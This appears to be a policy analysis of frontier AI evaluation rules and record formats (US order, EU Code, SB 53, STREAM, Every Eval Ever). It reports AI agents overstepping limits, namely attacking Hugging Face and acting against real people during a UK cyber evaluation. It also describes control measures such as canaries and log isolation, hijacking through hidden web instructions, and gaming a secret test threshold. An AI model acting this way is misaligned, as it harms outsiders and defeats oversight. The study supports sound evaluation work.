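Suppose a framework covers only models that solve at least 25 of 40 secret cyber tasks. Model A solves 30 and knows little biology. Model B solves 10, but would triple the share of novices who can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. The framework covers only Model A. Model B's cyber record cannot replace the missing trial with novices, because a cyber benchmark has no human participants.

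Developers' own safety policies address catastrophic risks beyond cyber attack, the only one the order covers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, found thresholds for help with biological weapons and for autonomous replication or automated AI research, as well as for cyber attacks, in the policies it studied. The 2025 edition counts twelve companies with such policies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly divides catastrophic risks into three common groups: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack and autonomous behaviour.

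Whether the order covers a model depends on the model's cyber skill, but the order does not limit what officials may test once they have access. They could also test Model A on biology if the developer agreed. Model B would still not be covered, because it never reaches the threshold for access.

### Model, product or company

Section 3 concerns AI models. Customers usually use a model through a product that adds safeguards, tools and a harness, and the company behind the product has its own staff and security. The procedure does not cover evaluations of the product or the company.

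For products, the framework lacks an evaluation that attacks the safeguards. Two developers could release equally capable models, one with strong safeguards and one with none. If the benchmark measures only ability, both models would be designated as covered, so the designation would not help a buyer choose between them. Customers may also run the model in a better harness than the government used, so the product can do more than the benchmark result suggests.

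The order excludes inspection of companies, so the government may learn what a model can do without learning whether its developer could prevent its theft or left other tests out of the model report. Section 3 mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access, apparently to protect the developer's property while officials have it. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and attempts to break the model. Companies can answer such questions in confidence, but Section 3 does not require them to answer.

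### The moment of testing

A developer might finish training a model on March 1 and let its own engineers use it from March 10. It might then give the government access on May 1 and release the model to trusted partners on May 31 and to the public on July 15. Government testers would have the model for 30 of the 136 days between the end of training and the public release. By the time they started, engineers would have used it for seven weeks. If the developer trained it further in June in response to the partners' comments, the public would get a version that the government had not tested.

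A test before release comes too late to prevent harm done during training or internal use. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* names three ways a model can do damage before release: staff misuse it, outsiders steal it, or it takes harmful actions on its own. The third happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

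The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, had a similar problem. It gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and had resumed most evaluation activity by October 1, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. A more thorough benchmark would not have prevented this incident, because it happened while the benchmark was being run.

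The order does let developers approach the government earlier, about models "under development". An early test could give advance warning about the finished model, but the result would apply to the unfinished one, so someone would have to test again when development ends.

Thirty days is also short for some evaluations. It contains 21 or 22 working days, close to the 20 that the EU Code suggests as a minimum for most evaluations. An automatically scored cyber benchmark should fit in that time, but a trial that has to recruit, train and observe 200 novices may well take longer.

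### Which models qualify

SB 53 uses a threshold of computing power, so a developer can work out in advance whether the law applies to a model. The order uses a threshold of ability, which has the advantage that a small, efficient model with dangerous skills can qualify, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it belongs in the testing programme. The NSA can presumably run its benchmark on any publicly available model, but it depends on developers to come forward with unreleased ones.

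The order gives no public definition of a covered model. According to TecnoAndroid, a narrow definition would let risky systems go unnoticed, while a broad one would cover more systems than agencies that have lost staff could properly assess. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the definition is too narrow, too broad or neither.

If nobody mentions a government review of a new model, readers cannot tell whether the developer did not take part or the model scored far below the threshold, just below it, or above it. These gaps prevent comparisons between models, so researchers cannot use the data to measure how fast cyber capability is growing across the industry.

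It is also unclear whether the framework covers models with published weights. Allen describes it as a review of certain models whose code is not public, but the order contains no such restriction. The order's procedure does suit closed models better, because a developer can't limit access to trusted partners once anyone can download the model.

### Who takes part

When participation is voluntary, a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the possible gaps in coverage, along with narrow criteria and a review that is too short. Voluntary evaluations therefore cannot support claims about the industry as a whole, because even if every reviewed model were harmless, that would be little evidence about the models whose developers declined.

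How voluntary the arrangement is in practice is disputed. Protect Democracy calls it a "secret de facto regulatory regime" in its lawsuit, according to Berg, and says the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. TecnoAndroid reports that the group also alleges OpenAI negotiated a private deal to restrict its most advanced models to partners chosen by the government. If that is right, participation may be more common than the text of the order suggests. But pressure to participate can also weaken evaluation, because a company that fears the consequences has less reason to volunteer its worst results.

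The order also matters to testers outside the United States. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts September reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. UK AISI stated that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October Britain's AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The order does not exclude foreign testers, but a government that helps choose who gets a model first can delay evaluation by other testers.

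### Who may see the results

Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House order gives trusted partners early access to a covered model but no right to see the assessment results, and it does not require officials to inform Congress, state regulators or the public. A rural hospital with early access would presumably know that the NSA considers the model highly capable, since that is what "covered" means. But it would not know which kinds of attack the model is good at, which it needs to know to prepare.

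An outsider cannot do any of the first section's five kinds of check on a classified assessment, because even the simplest, looking for missing items, requires access to the record. An insurer cannot use the result to price a risk, and California cannot compare it with the summary that the same developer publishes under SB 53.

NIST's testing centre, which had been the main federal channel for voluntary tests, has also stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, according to an Associated Press story published by N+, *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closeness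 to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

### Four evaluations under three frameworks

The table shows how these limits apply to four evaluations: a cyber range (a simulated network that the model tries to break into); a biology trial that compares novices with and without the model; a test of whether an agent stays within its instructions; and a review of how the developer uses the model internally.

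| Evaluation | Executive Order 14409 | EU Code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber range | In scope; the government measures, and the results are classified | In scope; the developer tests and reports to the AI Office | In scope for attacks without meaningful human oversight; the developer chooses the test and publishes a summary |
| Biology uplift trial | Outside the threshold; possible for a covered model if the developer agrees | The risk is in scope; a human trial is one option | The risk is in scope; no trial required |
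| Staying within instructions | Outside the benchmark | In scope under loss of control | In scope where it could lead to catastrophic harm |
| Review of internal use | Outside | Indirectly, through loss of control; the report is due when the model goes on the market | In scope; the state receives summaries of the developer's risk assessments |

One hypothetical model could be assessed under all four frameworks. It completes most of the cyber range and gives novices real help with biology. It oversteps its instructions in 2% of runs. By release, it has worked on its developer's own software for two months.

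Under the order, the NSA would learn about the cyber skill if the developer disclosed it, and would have no reason under Section 3 to ask about the rest. The EU's AI Office should learn of the first three findings, but only at release, after the two months of internal work. For biology, it might receive a comparison with expert scores instead of a trial. In California, the public would get summaries of whatever the developer counted as catastrophic risk, which might omit the 2% if the violations in the test were trivial. The state would separately receive a summary of any assessment of internal use, so SB 53 is the strongest of the three on this point.

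However, the order may produce the best evidence on the cyber range, because the government's own specialists can test the model on tasks the developer has never seen.

### The case for narrow, secret tests

The practical argument for a narrow programme is that the government can run it. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story in N+, and has lost staff. The NSA is far larger, but its expertise is in codes and computer networks, and nobody would expect it to run a trial with biology novices. Cyber tests are also well suited to automatic scoring. A government that insisted on covering every risk from the start might produce six poor tests instead of one good one.

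Keeping a test secret helps prevent its answers from leaking. techUK (2024), reporting on UK AISI's first months, wrote that the institute would keep its methods and detailed results private to prevent manipulation. Secret tests can also use secret information, and the AI Security Institute argues that state-backed evaluators have unique expertise for judging national security risks.

A realistic cyber task may contain a working method for attackers to break into software that thousands of organisations still use. Criminals who read a detailed result would also learn which model to steal and what to use it for.

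These arguments for secrecy are strong for the tasks, the answers and the details of unrepaired weaknesses, weaker for the exact threshold, and weaker still for the framework. A list of reviewed models, with the dates and length of access, would not help anyone to cheat or to break into a hospital. A government can evidently announce a testing programme and still hide the answers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions that NIST launched a testbed in July that measures models on sequestered data, which it keeps from developers.

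Classified information can still be exposed. Suppose a developer submits five versions of a model in a year and learns each time whether that version is covered. It could use the five results to estimate the threshold and train a sixth version to stay just below it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a central government store of sensitive model details is also a target for attackers.

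A narrow test is most harmful when people read its results too broadly. "The government has reviewed this model" may be true even if the review covered only cyber attacks. The easiest remedy would be for every public mention of a review to name the risk covered and the model version, which would not reveal any test questions.

### The October 2026 incident practices

Other documents cover some of what the order leaves out. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the most detailed of these, a list of ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The list uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, following a September 29 executive order on the government's vocabulary.

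The central term is "SI control incident", which a law firm's summary in the National Law Review describes as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the means of human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which is an attack on a computer system, an SI control incident is caused by the AI system itself. It can be an unauthorised payment or message to an outsider as well as a break-in.

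The practices follow an incident through five stages:

- Prepare: Give agents only the access they need, and expect them to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Begin a run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.
- Detect: Monitor the model, its harness, the computer and the network, and keep agents away from the logs. Plant "canaries", which are decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area.
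- Respond: Stop the affected run, pause similar agents, and preserve the model weights, logs and rejected tool calls needed for an investigation.
- Recover: Rebuild from verified copies, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- Report: Inform the parties whose systems the agent compromised, meet any legal duties, and voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near-misses.

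Unlike Section 3 of the order, the voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover an agent's conduct as well as its ability, apply during training and testing, and address the company's controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA says the intended targets include pre-deployment agents with reduced safeguards and other non-public systems. The article also says companies should work with independent auditors and evaluators to assess their monitoring.

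The response stage is also useful for verification. If a developer claims that an agent left its permitted area only once, an investigator with tamper-resistant logs can check the claim.

The definition of a control incident covers only "uninstructed" actions, which excludes those an adversary told the agent to take, for instance through hidden instructions on a web page. If an agent empties a bank account because a hacker tricked it, this is not primarily a control incident, although the customer loses the same money as if the agent had acted on its own. A developer that counted only control incidents could therefore report none in a year for a model that outsiders found easy to hijack, so resistance to hijacking needs a separate test.

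The practices are voluntary and do not cover how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. The National Law Review's contributors expect them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct in contracts and lawsuits. That is a lawyers' forecast, but it is plausible because a court deciding whether a developer was careless will look for a standard to apply.

Biology does appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary document that executives of six companies signed on September 29. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team is to check the controls, and a board committee is to oversee them. The accord prescribes no testing method, so two companies could both comply and still produce results that can't be compared.

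### The British programme on risks during development

The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) focuses on the development stage. Published on October 12, 2026, it argued that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, especially since risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. The institute set out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent. It plans to develop them with companies and other governments, and they could later inform formal standards. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the guidance as addressing gaps in both training and evaluation.

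This moves testing earlier and changes what is tested. A check during development has to examine how a company runs its training and what its agents can access, because there is no finished model to benchmark yet. The institute has some practical knowledge of how such controls fail from its own incident in the summer.

UK AISI does not want to make the practices compulsory, and it could not do so alone. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. They credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so the voluntary arrangement has achieved a good deal. But the interruption in September showed how easily companies can withdraw their cooperation, possibly at the request of a government that is not a party to the arrangement.

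A binding rule may instead come from amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the AI minister announced on the same day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the amendments would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses and allow for a proper review of serious ones. Much of the detail is undecided, including which organisations would have to report. If the duty covers developers and their unreleased models, British officials would hear about harm during training whether or not the company had volunteered for a test.

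## What a standard evaluation record contains

Even when a government asks a developer good questions, nobody can check the answers if they lack the necessary details. Researchers have designed several formats for a standard record. STREAM lists what developers should include in a model report for human readers. Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards organise results as data so that software can sort and compare thousands of them.

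### STREAM's criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, sets out 28 criteria in six groups for reports on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Each criterion has minimum requirements and further requirements for full compliance. On each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting only the minimum and a full point for also meeting all or most of the further requirements.

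| Group (number of criteria) | Minimum, for half a point | Added for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | Who might misuse the model and how; whether the test can show that an ability is present or absent; one sample task with an answer | Which scores would count as strong evidence, why, and whether the developer chose them before the test; whether the sample is typical |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number of tasks; answer format; who designed the test; who or what graded it | How the developer chose a subset of tasks; checks on the answer key; a statistic for agreement between graders |
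| Elicitation (3) | Model version; active safeguards; a list of elicitation methods | How the tested version differs from the released one; effort spent on getting around safeguards; prompts, settings and resource limits |
| Model performance (3) | Main score with a margin of error; results under other conditions, or a statement that there are none | Number of runs; reason for the choice of statistic |
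| Baseline (5) | Number, qualifications and scores of the people who took the test, or a reason for having no human comparison and another yardstick | How the developer recruited and motivated them, or evidence for the reason |
| Interpretation (5) | Conclusion and its effect on decisions; what would have changed it; likely improvement in the next few months; time available to consider the results; whether staff disagreed | Weight given to each test; whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance; how it settled disagreements |

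Some of the criteria are alternatives. A multiple-choice test needs no human or AI grader, so six of the nine criteria on construction and grading do not apply. If the test has a human baseline, it has 20 criteria to meet. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough to scrutinise only if it gets full marks on every criterion that applies. They added the half points to credit reports that are incomplete but still useful.

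The criterion on scores that count as evidence matters because a test can be good at showing that a model lacks an ability but poor at showing that it has one. In STREAM's sample text, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test would rule out expert-level troubleshooting. Science students without special training score 60%, and answering such questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores lower is very unlikely to be dangerous in this way. A score above 60% proves much less and only means the developer should test further.

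All of this information has to be in the model report. If a benchmark's paper includes a human baseline, a developer that leaves it out of the report gets no credit for it. Developers also have to say where they changed someone else's test. For its o3 model, for example, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. A reader who did not know this might compare scores on the two versions.

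STREAM measures the quality of the report rather than the test, so a developer can get full marks for a bad test if the report lets readers see that it is bad.

The criteria are also not sufficient for uplift trials, although many of them still apply. After interviewing people who had run such trials, McCaslin and colleagues recommended that a report also explain:

- how the researchers defined a "novice" and recruited the participants;
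- how much training the participants had in using AI;
- which models and safeguards the group with AI access had;
- how the researchers kept the control group away from AI.

The last of these is harder than it sounds, because ordinary search engines now show AI-generated answers and participants can use a chatbot at home.

### How STREAM treats sensitive details

A full account of a weapons-related evaluation could help someone build a weapon. STREAM therefore lets developers leave out dangerous details without losing points if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body adds a statement to the public report.

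A redacted report can still be useful. STREAM's sample task blacks out the name of the pathogen and the steps of the method but keeps the approximate length of each missing passage. A reader can tell that the model wrote about 600 words of protocol, and so roughly how demanding the task was, without learning the protocol. McCaslin and colleagues mark the places where they expect publication to be hazardous, including methods for getting around safeguards, but developers may also redact other details if they reasonably believe that publishing them would do harm.

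STREAM largely leaves open what the independent body's statement should contain. A statement about the missing details could be "We have received the prompts" or "We repeated the test and got the same score", but only the second confirms a result. A standard form that lists each check and whether the body carried it out would help.

### Every Eval Ever and Inspect logs

STREAM reports are prose, so comparing 500 of them would take a long time. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a common file format for results and a public collection of records that anyone can add to. As an example of the confusion this is meant to end, the paper cites the model LLaMA 65B, whose published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, include both 63.7 and 48.8 because different harnesses were used.

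Each record describes one run and has up to five blocks:

- Source: who produced the result, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard.
- Model: its name, and the service or software that ran it, because the same model can give different outputs on different services.
- Generation settings: for instance the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the maximum length of an answer.
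- Results: each score, with its range, its margin of error and whether a higher number is better.
- Single items: the prompt, output, correct answer and score for every task, and every tool call if the model worked as an agent.

A field in the source block records who ran the test. Contributors enter "first party" for the developer, "third party" for an independent tester, or "self" for their own run. The field has no separate value for an evaluator whom the developer pays, so readers have to find that information elsewhere.

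The results block also has to define the score, because programs can calculate the same measure differently. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. Batzner and colleagues show that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard text under one program and 8.79 under another. The model's total error is the same, but one program averages it over words and the other over tokens, the shorter pieces that models split text into.

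Results on individual test items can reveal faults that an average score hides. When the team re-ran some published tests, it found that the official record for one model, Pythia, contained empty answers on a reasoning test, all scored as zero. In the new run, the model answered and got a few tasks right. Anyone who had seen only the official average would have concluded that the model could not do any of the tasks.

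The format requires very little, however. The blocks for generation settings and individual items are optional, so a valid record may lack the information needed to re-run or re-score the test. If a setting is unknown, the record shows the gap instead of a default value. Batzner and colleagues chose this approach so that they could include old results, which a strict standard would exclude. The format also covers tests that involve several agents or human preferences less well.

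Much of the data can come straight from testing software. Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute, logs each run, and a converter turns the log into an Every Eval Ever record. According to Batzner and colleagues, the log contains the task and its dataset, the model, the software versions, the settings, the planned steps, the overall results and a trace of each attempt. The converted record can include how long each attempt took, how many tokens it used, any errors, and why it stopped. The reason for stopping matters in a capability test because a model that ran out of budget might have succeeded with a larger one, while a model that ended the attempt itself might not have.

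The log can also show which version of a model the testers used. A tester may have requested "gpt-4o-mini", while the log shows that the answers came from the version dated July 18, 2024. Someone who wants to re-run the test a year later needs the dated name.

But neither the log nor the common format has a standard place for the threat, the threshold or the decision. People have to explain why they ran the evaluation and what they concluded, in addition to the software's record of what happened in the run.

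### Evaluation Cards

A collection of records is of limited use to an official who has an hour to read about a model. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine the run data from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and display the result on a website. They drew their framework from 52 papers on evaluation practice and tested the design in interviews with evaluators and policy staff. It follows a test through five parts:

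1. Design: the goal, the ability the test is meant to measure, and the tasks.
2. Before execution: the protocol, scoring, trial runs, and precautions against leaked answers and cheating.
3. Execution: the logs, settings and any changes during the run.
4. Lifecycle: access to the data, later use and maintenance.
5. Reporting and publication: what the testers disclose, and whether others can repeat the test.

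The website shows only part of this. Public documents often don't mention trial runs or promises made before a test, so Ghosh and colleagues limited the cards mostly to items that software can find in those documents. They chose 28 fields, which are unrelated to STREAM's 28 criteria.

Each score on a card has a path that shows exactly what it measures. The paper's example is the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The path has five levels:

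| Level | Entry for the GPT-5 score |
|---|---|
| Family of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | MATH-500 |
| Split, or subset | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | Accuracy |

The 0.994 is therefore the share of correct answers on the advanced part of one version of MATH, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Elsewhere in the paper, three organisations give GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 that range from 84.7% to 98.9%, the highest also from Artificial Analysis. A subset can have a higher score than the whole test, which may explain why 99.4% is above this range, but Ghosh and colleagues do not say so. Someone who labelled a score only "GPT-5 on MATH" could choose between numbers almost 15 percentage points apart.

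The cards also carry four signals, which software calculates from the records:

- Reproducibility: does the record give the temperature and the maximum output length, and for agents also the plan and limits of the run? This is a low bar, since it leaves out the hardware and other sources of variation.
- Completeness: how many of the 28 fields have an entry? A full card can describe a poor test.
- Provenance: did the developer or someone else report the result, and which known risks does the benchmark have? The signal relies on what contributors say about themselves.
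- Comparability: do scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters? The calculation ignores chance, and on a test of 40 tasks a single task already moves the score by 2.5 percentage points.

Readers can choose between two views of the same data, neither of which grades the evaluation. The research view lists the missing settings by name, and the summary view describes them in plain language, for example "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

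### A complete record of an invented evaluation

The designs complement each other, because STREAM covers the reasoning and the machine-readable formats cover the run. The record below combines them for the first section's claim that a model "did not reach our threshold for cyber attack". Northfield AI, its model Heron 2 and all the figures are invented.

A completeness check always reveals a blank field if the reader knows which fields to expect. The last column therefore names the other check that fails, or becomes much less informative, when the field is blank.

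| Field | Invented entry | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | Cyber evaluation record 1.0 | Completeness: the reader does not know which fields to expect |
| Question | Can Heron 2, with its safeguards off, break into a small company's network without human help? | Fresh test: the evaluator cannot choose tasks that address the same question |
| Threat | A lone criminal with some technical training and $5,000 for computing | Fresh test: the evaluator does not know how much effort to allow |
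| Threshold | 15 of 40 tasks; the company chose it on March 2 and sent it to a government institute before testing | Inspection: investigators cannot tell whether the company moved it later |
| Tester | Northfield's own cyber team, so a first party | Inspection: investigators do not know whose files and staff to ask for |
| Model version | Version of March 5; customers get the version of April 1, which had more safety training | Re-running: the checker may use a different model |
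| Safeguards | Refusal training removed, output filters off | Re-running: refusals may lower the score |
| Tasks | 40 hidden-flag tasks: 14 on websites, 10 on analysing programs, 8 on encryption, 8 on networks; files attached | Re-running: the checker has nothing to run |
| Harness | Inspect agent with a command line and Python but no internet; code attached | Re-running: other tools may change the score |
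| Settings | Temperature 1.0; five attempts per task; 4 million tokens per attempt (about $20), then 8 million (about $40) | Re-running: a different budget may change the score |
| Elicitation | 120 hours of work on prompts, with 10 separate practice tasks; no further training | Fresh test: nobody can tell whether extra effort explains a higher score |
| Scoring rule | Software compares the flags; one success in five attempts solves a task | Re-scoring: a checker who averages all attempts gets another figure |
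| Exclusions | With the smaller budget, the only success on one task came from a flag in a leftover setup file, so it counts as a failure; the team repeated three attempts after a tool broke | Re-scoring: the checker gets 7 tasks instead of 6 |
| Run log | 403 attempts with all messages and tool calls | Re-scoring: the checker has nothing to grade |
| Result | 6 of 40 tasks (95% interval: 7% to 29%); with the larger budget, 12 of 40 (18% to 45%) | Re-scoring and re-running: the checker has no figure to compare with |
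| Human baseline | Four professional security testers with 10 tasks each and 8 hours per task solved 27 of 40 | Fresh test: nobody can tell whether the new tasks are harder |
| Validity checks | A search of the training data found no task texts; staff read 40 of the logs | Inspection: investigators cannot confirm a search that nobody described |
| Conclusion | Below the threshold, but the score was still rising; 15 tasks at any budget would reverse the conclusion | Fresh test: nobody knows which new result would overturn the claim |
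| Decision | The safety committee approved release on April 6, 17 days after the last test, with a filter for cyber requests; one of five members wanted a larger budget first | Inspection: investigators cannot compare the stated reasons with the minutes |
| Other tests | Two more cyber tests of the same model, one of which the team stopped early | Inspection: investigators may never learn that these tests exist |

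The row on other tests goes beyond the published designs. STREAM asks for other evidence that influenced the conclusion, but a developer could leave out an abandoned test by deciding that it had no influence. Requiring a full list of tests makes it harder to report only the ones that went well.

The company's claim is true, since neither result reached 15 tasks. But a reader of the whole record would trust it much less than a reader of the headline. Doubling the budget doubled the score. If we treat the 40 tasks as a sample of many similar ones, the interval for the higher score extends to 45%, which is above the threshold of 15 tasks (37.5%). The criminal in the threat description could also afford 125 attempts with the larger budget, while the testers allowed five per task. The committee member who wanted to continue testing therefore had good reasons.

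### Public and confidential versions

Northfield could publish most of this record unchanged, including the question, the threat, the threshold, the settings, the scoring rule, the results and the conclusion. The two versions differ in these fields:

| Field | Confidential version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | How the team removed the refusals | The fact that the team removed them |
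| Tasks | All 40 with solutions | Number and types; one task that the company no longer uses, with an answer and its difficulty |
| Harness | Full code and prompts | List of tools and one sample prompt |
| Exclusions | The affected logs and the location of the leftover file | Number of attempts and the reasons |
| Run log | All 403 attempts | Number of attempts, a checksum and one edited excerpt |
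| Decision | Minutes and names | Committee, date, reasons and the dissent |
| Other tests | Names, dates and results | Number of tests and the reason for leaving out their results |

A government institute that received the confidential version could add a statement such as this invented one: "We received all 40 tasks, the code and the log. We regraded the 403 attempts under the stated rule and got the published results. We did not run the model." Members of the public could themselves check only whether the record is complete. They would have to rely on the institute for the regrading, but they would know that regrading was the only check it had done.

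The checksum connects the two versions. It is a short code that software calculates from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. Every Eval Ever has fields for the checksum and row count of the file that contains the individual items. If Northfield publishes the code in April and an investigator asks for the log in October, the investigator can recalculate the code to check whether the file has changed. A matching code shows that nobody has changed the log since April, but not that the results were recorded honestly in the first place.

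The confidential version should contain the complete log. If the AI Office received only the EU Code's minimum of five random samples per evaluation, it would see five of the 403 attempts, with about a 1% chance of seeing the one with the leftover file.

### The burden on developers

Developers often test models under severe time pressure before a release, so a long form may take time away from testing. McCaslin and colleagues reply that STREAM mostly asks developers to describe work they already do. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also provide a three-page template, and suggest that developers reuse the threat descriptions from their safety policies and let outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best. They hope this might even save companies time, but they report no measurements of how long a developer needs to complete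 the form.

The reply is convincing for facts that the testers already have. In the invented record, Inspect could fill in all or part of about seven of the 20 fields, including the settings, the result and the log. The reply is less convincing for the human baseline, which took up to 320 hours of professional work. STREAM accepts high cost as a reason for having no baseline, but the developer has to explain the omission and offer another basis for comparison, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with earlier models brings back the problem of small steps.

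Ghosh and colleagues are more pessimistic about forms. They argue that earlier documentation schemes had little uptake because evaluators had to enter the same information repeatedly, and that software should collect it instead. But software can find only published information, so this approach saves the most work where developers already disclose a lot, and it cannot recover a threshold or a dissenting vote that the company never wrote down.

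Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Other researchers can save that money by using the records, but the developer that files a record does the work and gets little of the saving. A voluntary format will therefore probably attract academic results more easily than results from the confidential tests that governments care about most.

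### Filling in forms without substance

A company could complete every field and still tell its readers very little. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this with specific questions. They ask about the qualifications of the people who wrote a test's answer key and whether anyone checked their work, because asking how the developer created the test invites a vague paragraph. Five people tried a late draft on two real model reports, and the team clarified the wording where the five disagreed.

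This makes empty answers harder to give, but several requirements apply only "where applicable", such as the duty to mention problems in recruiting human participants. If a report mentions none, a reader cannot tell whether there were no problems or the company left them out. McCaslin and colleagues admit that such omissions will often be hard to notice.

The total score can also mislead. A report that meets only the minimum on all 20 applicable criteria gets 10 points, as does one that fully meets ten and omits the rest. If the second report omits the model version and the elicitation, it is much less useful for checking a claim. A government that adopted STREAM should make a few such criteria compulsory rather than set a pass mark for the total.

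Ghosh and colleagues use "safetywashing" for the broader danger that a developer may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. They therefore avoid grades and pass marks, but concede that they cannot fully prevent this misreading. The other checks protect better against it. A company that invents its answers can pass a completeness check indefinitely, but it runs a serious risk of being caught if an institute may ask for the log at any time and grade it again.

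### Disclosure that helps attackers or spoils a test

The two main arguments for keeping government tests secret are that details can help attackers and that published tasks can end up in training data. Both arguments also apply to evaluation records.

STREAM drew on advice from biosecurity experts and people who knew the companies' testing, and it changed or removed criteria that these reviewers considered too sensitive. For the remaining criteria, it relies on redaction and the independent body. This works well for the tasks and attack methods, which few public readers need to understand a result. The margin of error, the number of attempts and the graders' qualifications don't help attackers, so secrecy is not a good reason to leave them out.

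STREAM requires a sample task. A developer can publish one without spoiling the test if it then stops using that task, as Northfield does in the invented record. Every Eval Ever keeps individual items in a separate file, so a developer can share the overall results and withhold the tasks.

The developer decides what counts as sensitive, which is the weak point. If it declares all its elicitation details sensitive and an institute adds a favourable sentence, the report can get full marks while the public learns almost nothing about how hard the testers tried. A duty to describe the removed material, as in SB 53, helps a little. A record could also have the institute state, for each missing item, whether it agrees that publication would be dangerous.

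## What surveys of published evaluation reports have found

Most published evaluations give far less detail than the invented Heron 2 record. Researchers have measured how much is missing from public benchmark results, developers' model reports and companies' published safety policies. They used different criteria for each, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

### Public benchmark results

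The largest of these surveys is the audit that Ghosh and colleagues published with their Evaluation Cards in June 2026. It covers results that 30 organisations contributed, on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The abstract gives totals of 101,843 results and ten interviews, while the body gives 101,955 results and lists twelve interviewees. The body's result count matches a snapshot dated June 4, and the difference is too small to affect the findings.

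| Figure | What it measures | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | Combinations that lack the temperature or the maximum output length or, for agents, the plan or limits of the run | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| 10.7% | Share of the 28 documentation fields that have an entry, for the median benchmark | 635 benchmarks |
| 98.2% | Pairs for which only one party has reported a result | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
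| 51.9% | Groups in which the organisations' scores differ by more than the 5% threshold | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric |

Only 1,763 combinations had even the few settings that the audit required. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agent results included the plan or the limits of the run. Anyone re-running these tests would have to guess the missing settings or ask for them.

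However, every combination counts equally, so a single leaderboard that leaves out its settings can add thousands of gaps. The general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro has 5,079 results, 98% of them incomplete. The 96.5% therefore describes the typical published score, and the typical tester may be more or less careful than this figure suggests.

The second figure, a median completeness of 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields, probably reflects how many benchmarks a separate program had processed as much as how well their designers documented them. Most of the fields depend on benchmark descriptions that this program generates, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%. No benchmark, with or without a description, had a link to a preregistration, a plan that testers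 publish before they run a test.

The last two figures concern agreement between testers. Ghosh and colleagues found a difference above the threshold in 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs that had results from more than one party. Where organisations reported the same metric, the share was 51.9%. The two figures are compatible if the parties in most of the 900 pairs reported different metrics, which could not be compared, though the paper does not state this.

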